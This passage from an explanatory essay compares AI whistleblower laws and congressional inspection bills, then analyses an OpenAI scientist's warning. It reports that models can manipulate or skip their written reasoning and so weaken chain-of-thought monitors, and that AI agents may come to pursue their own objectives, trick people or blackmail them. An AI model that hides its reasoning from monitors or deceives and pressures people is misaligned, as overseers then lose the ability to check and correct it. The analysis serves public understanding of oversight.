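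| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Breaches of federal law, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the danger is specific and the company's response was inadequate |

SB 53 counts a danger only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the harm must come from a single incident, so a danger that would build up through many small failures may not count. The law's special protections also apply only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but the law doesn't cover a post on X. Large developers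 must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which partly meets the letter's second demand.

The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which now applies to the AI Act. The directive normally protects employees only if they report a breach, but under the Act, some failures to prepare for future harm are themselves breaches. For example, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who says the company skipped the assessment is reporting a breach even if no harm has occurred. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when authorities haven't acted or the danger is imminent. It therefore comes closest to the letter's fourth demand.

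Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action on it. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass the protections.

Grassley's bill would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a covered danger or violation to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several gaps. The bill covers a company's employees and contractors but might not cover an outside evaluator's staff, who can see whether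 a company reports test results selectively. It also doesn't protect public disclosures. And because a danger counts only if the company failed "to appropriately respond", a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. These critics campaign for whistleblowers, but anyone can check their objections against the bill's wording.

A report that a company ignored signs that a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify under SB 53 and the American bill. Evan Hubinger's forecast of extinction probably wouldn't qualify under any of the three, because he didn't describe a breach or a specific danger that his company had ignored. People can make such forecasts without revealing secrets, so the letter's first demand, an end to agreements that forbid criticism, would help them more than a right to report to a regulator.

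### What the bills in Congress would let the government inspect

As of December 4, 2026, three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress, and none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who would do the testing and what would happen afterwards:

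- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Independent organizations would do the testing, and companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **FRONTIER Act:** Independent organizations would do the testing, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

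The SAFE AI Act would do the most to help outsiders check insiders' warnings, because many of those warnings concern models the public hasn't seen. The government could also make companies keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and keep people involved in AI research. Two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, are behind the bill. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it "brings in an outside set of eyes".

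Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in those 18 months, growing 32-fold. The evaluators would then face very different models from those that prompted the law. Congress could get some evidence sooner from a narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the bill would direct a federal AI center to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors by themselves.

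Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent could consistently support this monitoring and oppose licensing. But inspection powers help only if officials use them. The SEC, for example, had the power to check Bernard Madoff's trades but didn't.

### Five questions for citizens and journalists

People without these powers can still get a good deal out of a warning by asking five questions in order:

1. What exactly is the person claiming? Write down each claim separately, and don't add dates, probabilities or the word "extinction" if the speaker didn't use them.
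2. Is each claim a report of a fact, a judgement about present practice, or a forecast?
3. Which way does the speaker's stake push on that claim?
4. Who agrees, and did they reach that view independently?
5. What could someone check, and who has the power to do it?

The order matters because the same person can stand to gain from one claim and lose from another, so a reader who starts with motives may accept or dismiss all of that person's claims together.

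The warning that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on September 6, 2026 is a good one to practice on. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He gave no probability of catastrophe and didn't mention extinction. Four of his main claims were:

| Claim | Kind | Support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable | Fact | Internal evaluations, with three explanations |
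| No company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer | Judgement | Weaknesses in current training methods |
| AI could keep improving this fast until it largely drives its own development | Forecast | "Internal results" that he didn't describe |
| Some AI agents will pursue their own objectives and may trick or blackmail people | Forecast | General reasoning about more capable agents |

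The monitoring method relies on advanced models writing out their reasoning before they act. Other systems read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything. But Pachocki explained that the reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

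His stake makes some of these claims less credible and others more credible. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and investors might like to hear that its next models will be another large leap. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published a separate post about its faster research that same weekend. The forecast of rapid progress therefore deserves less weight, as does Pachocki's statement that OpenAI's newest model is "significantly better aligned" than an earlier one. His admission about monitoring is more credible because he called monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its models are aligned, and a customer or regulator could hold the admission against the company.

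He also argued that defending against dangerous AI would require more powerful AI. This may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI. OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model nine days earlier. His call for mandatory safety rules is harder to interpret, since the rules would restrain both OpenAI and its competitors.

Many people agreed with him, but few did so independently. Pachocki had already signed the July letter, so his general concern wasn't new, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned two days after the essay appeared, had recently been his colleague at OpenAI. Anthropic's finding that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident was better support for the claim about monitoring, because Anthropic is a competitor and was studying its own model. Nathan Lambert, who knows the technology well, disagrees with the forecast that AI will soon drive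 its own development.

A reader might therefore change their estimate a lot in response to one claim and only a little in response to another. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Pachocki would report that monitoring was getting worse if it was, and a 3 percent chance if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio of 10 would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 91 percent. If he would be only 1.5 times as likely to forecast self-improving AI when it was close as when it wasn't, the forecast would raise an estimate of 20 percent to just 27 percent.

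The monitoring claim is also the easiest to check. A journalist could ask OpenAI to publish the evaluation results for each of its recent models, and a Senate committee could demand them. The UK AI Security Institute could run similar tests if OpenAI gave it access to the models' reasoning. Pachocki's forecast is too vague to score because it refers only to "the next few years", but an interviewer could ask him what he expects AI to do without human help by a particular date. He also expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace, which anyone can check by counting them.
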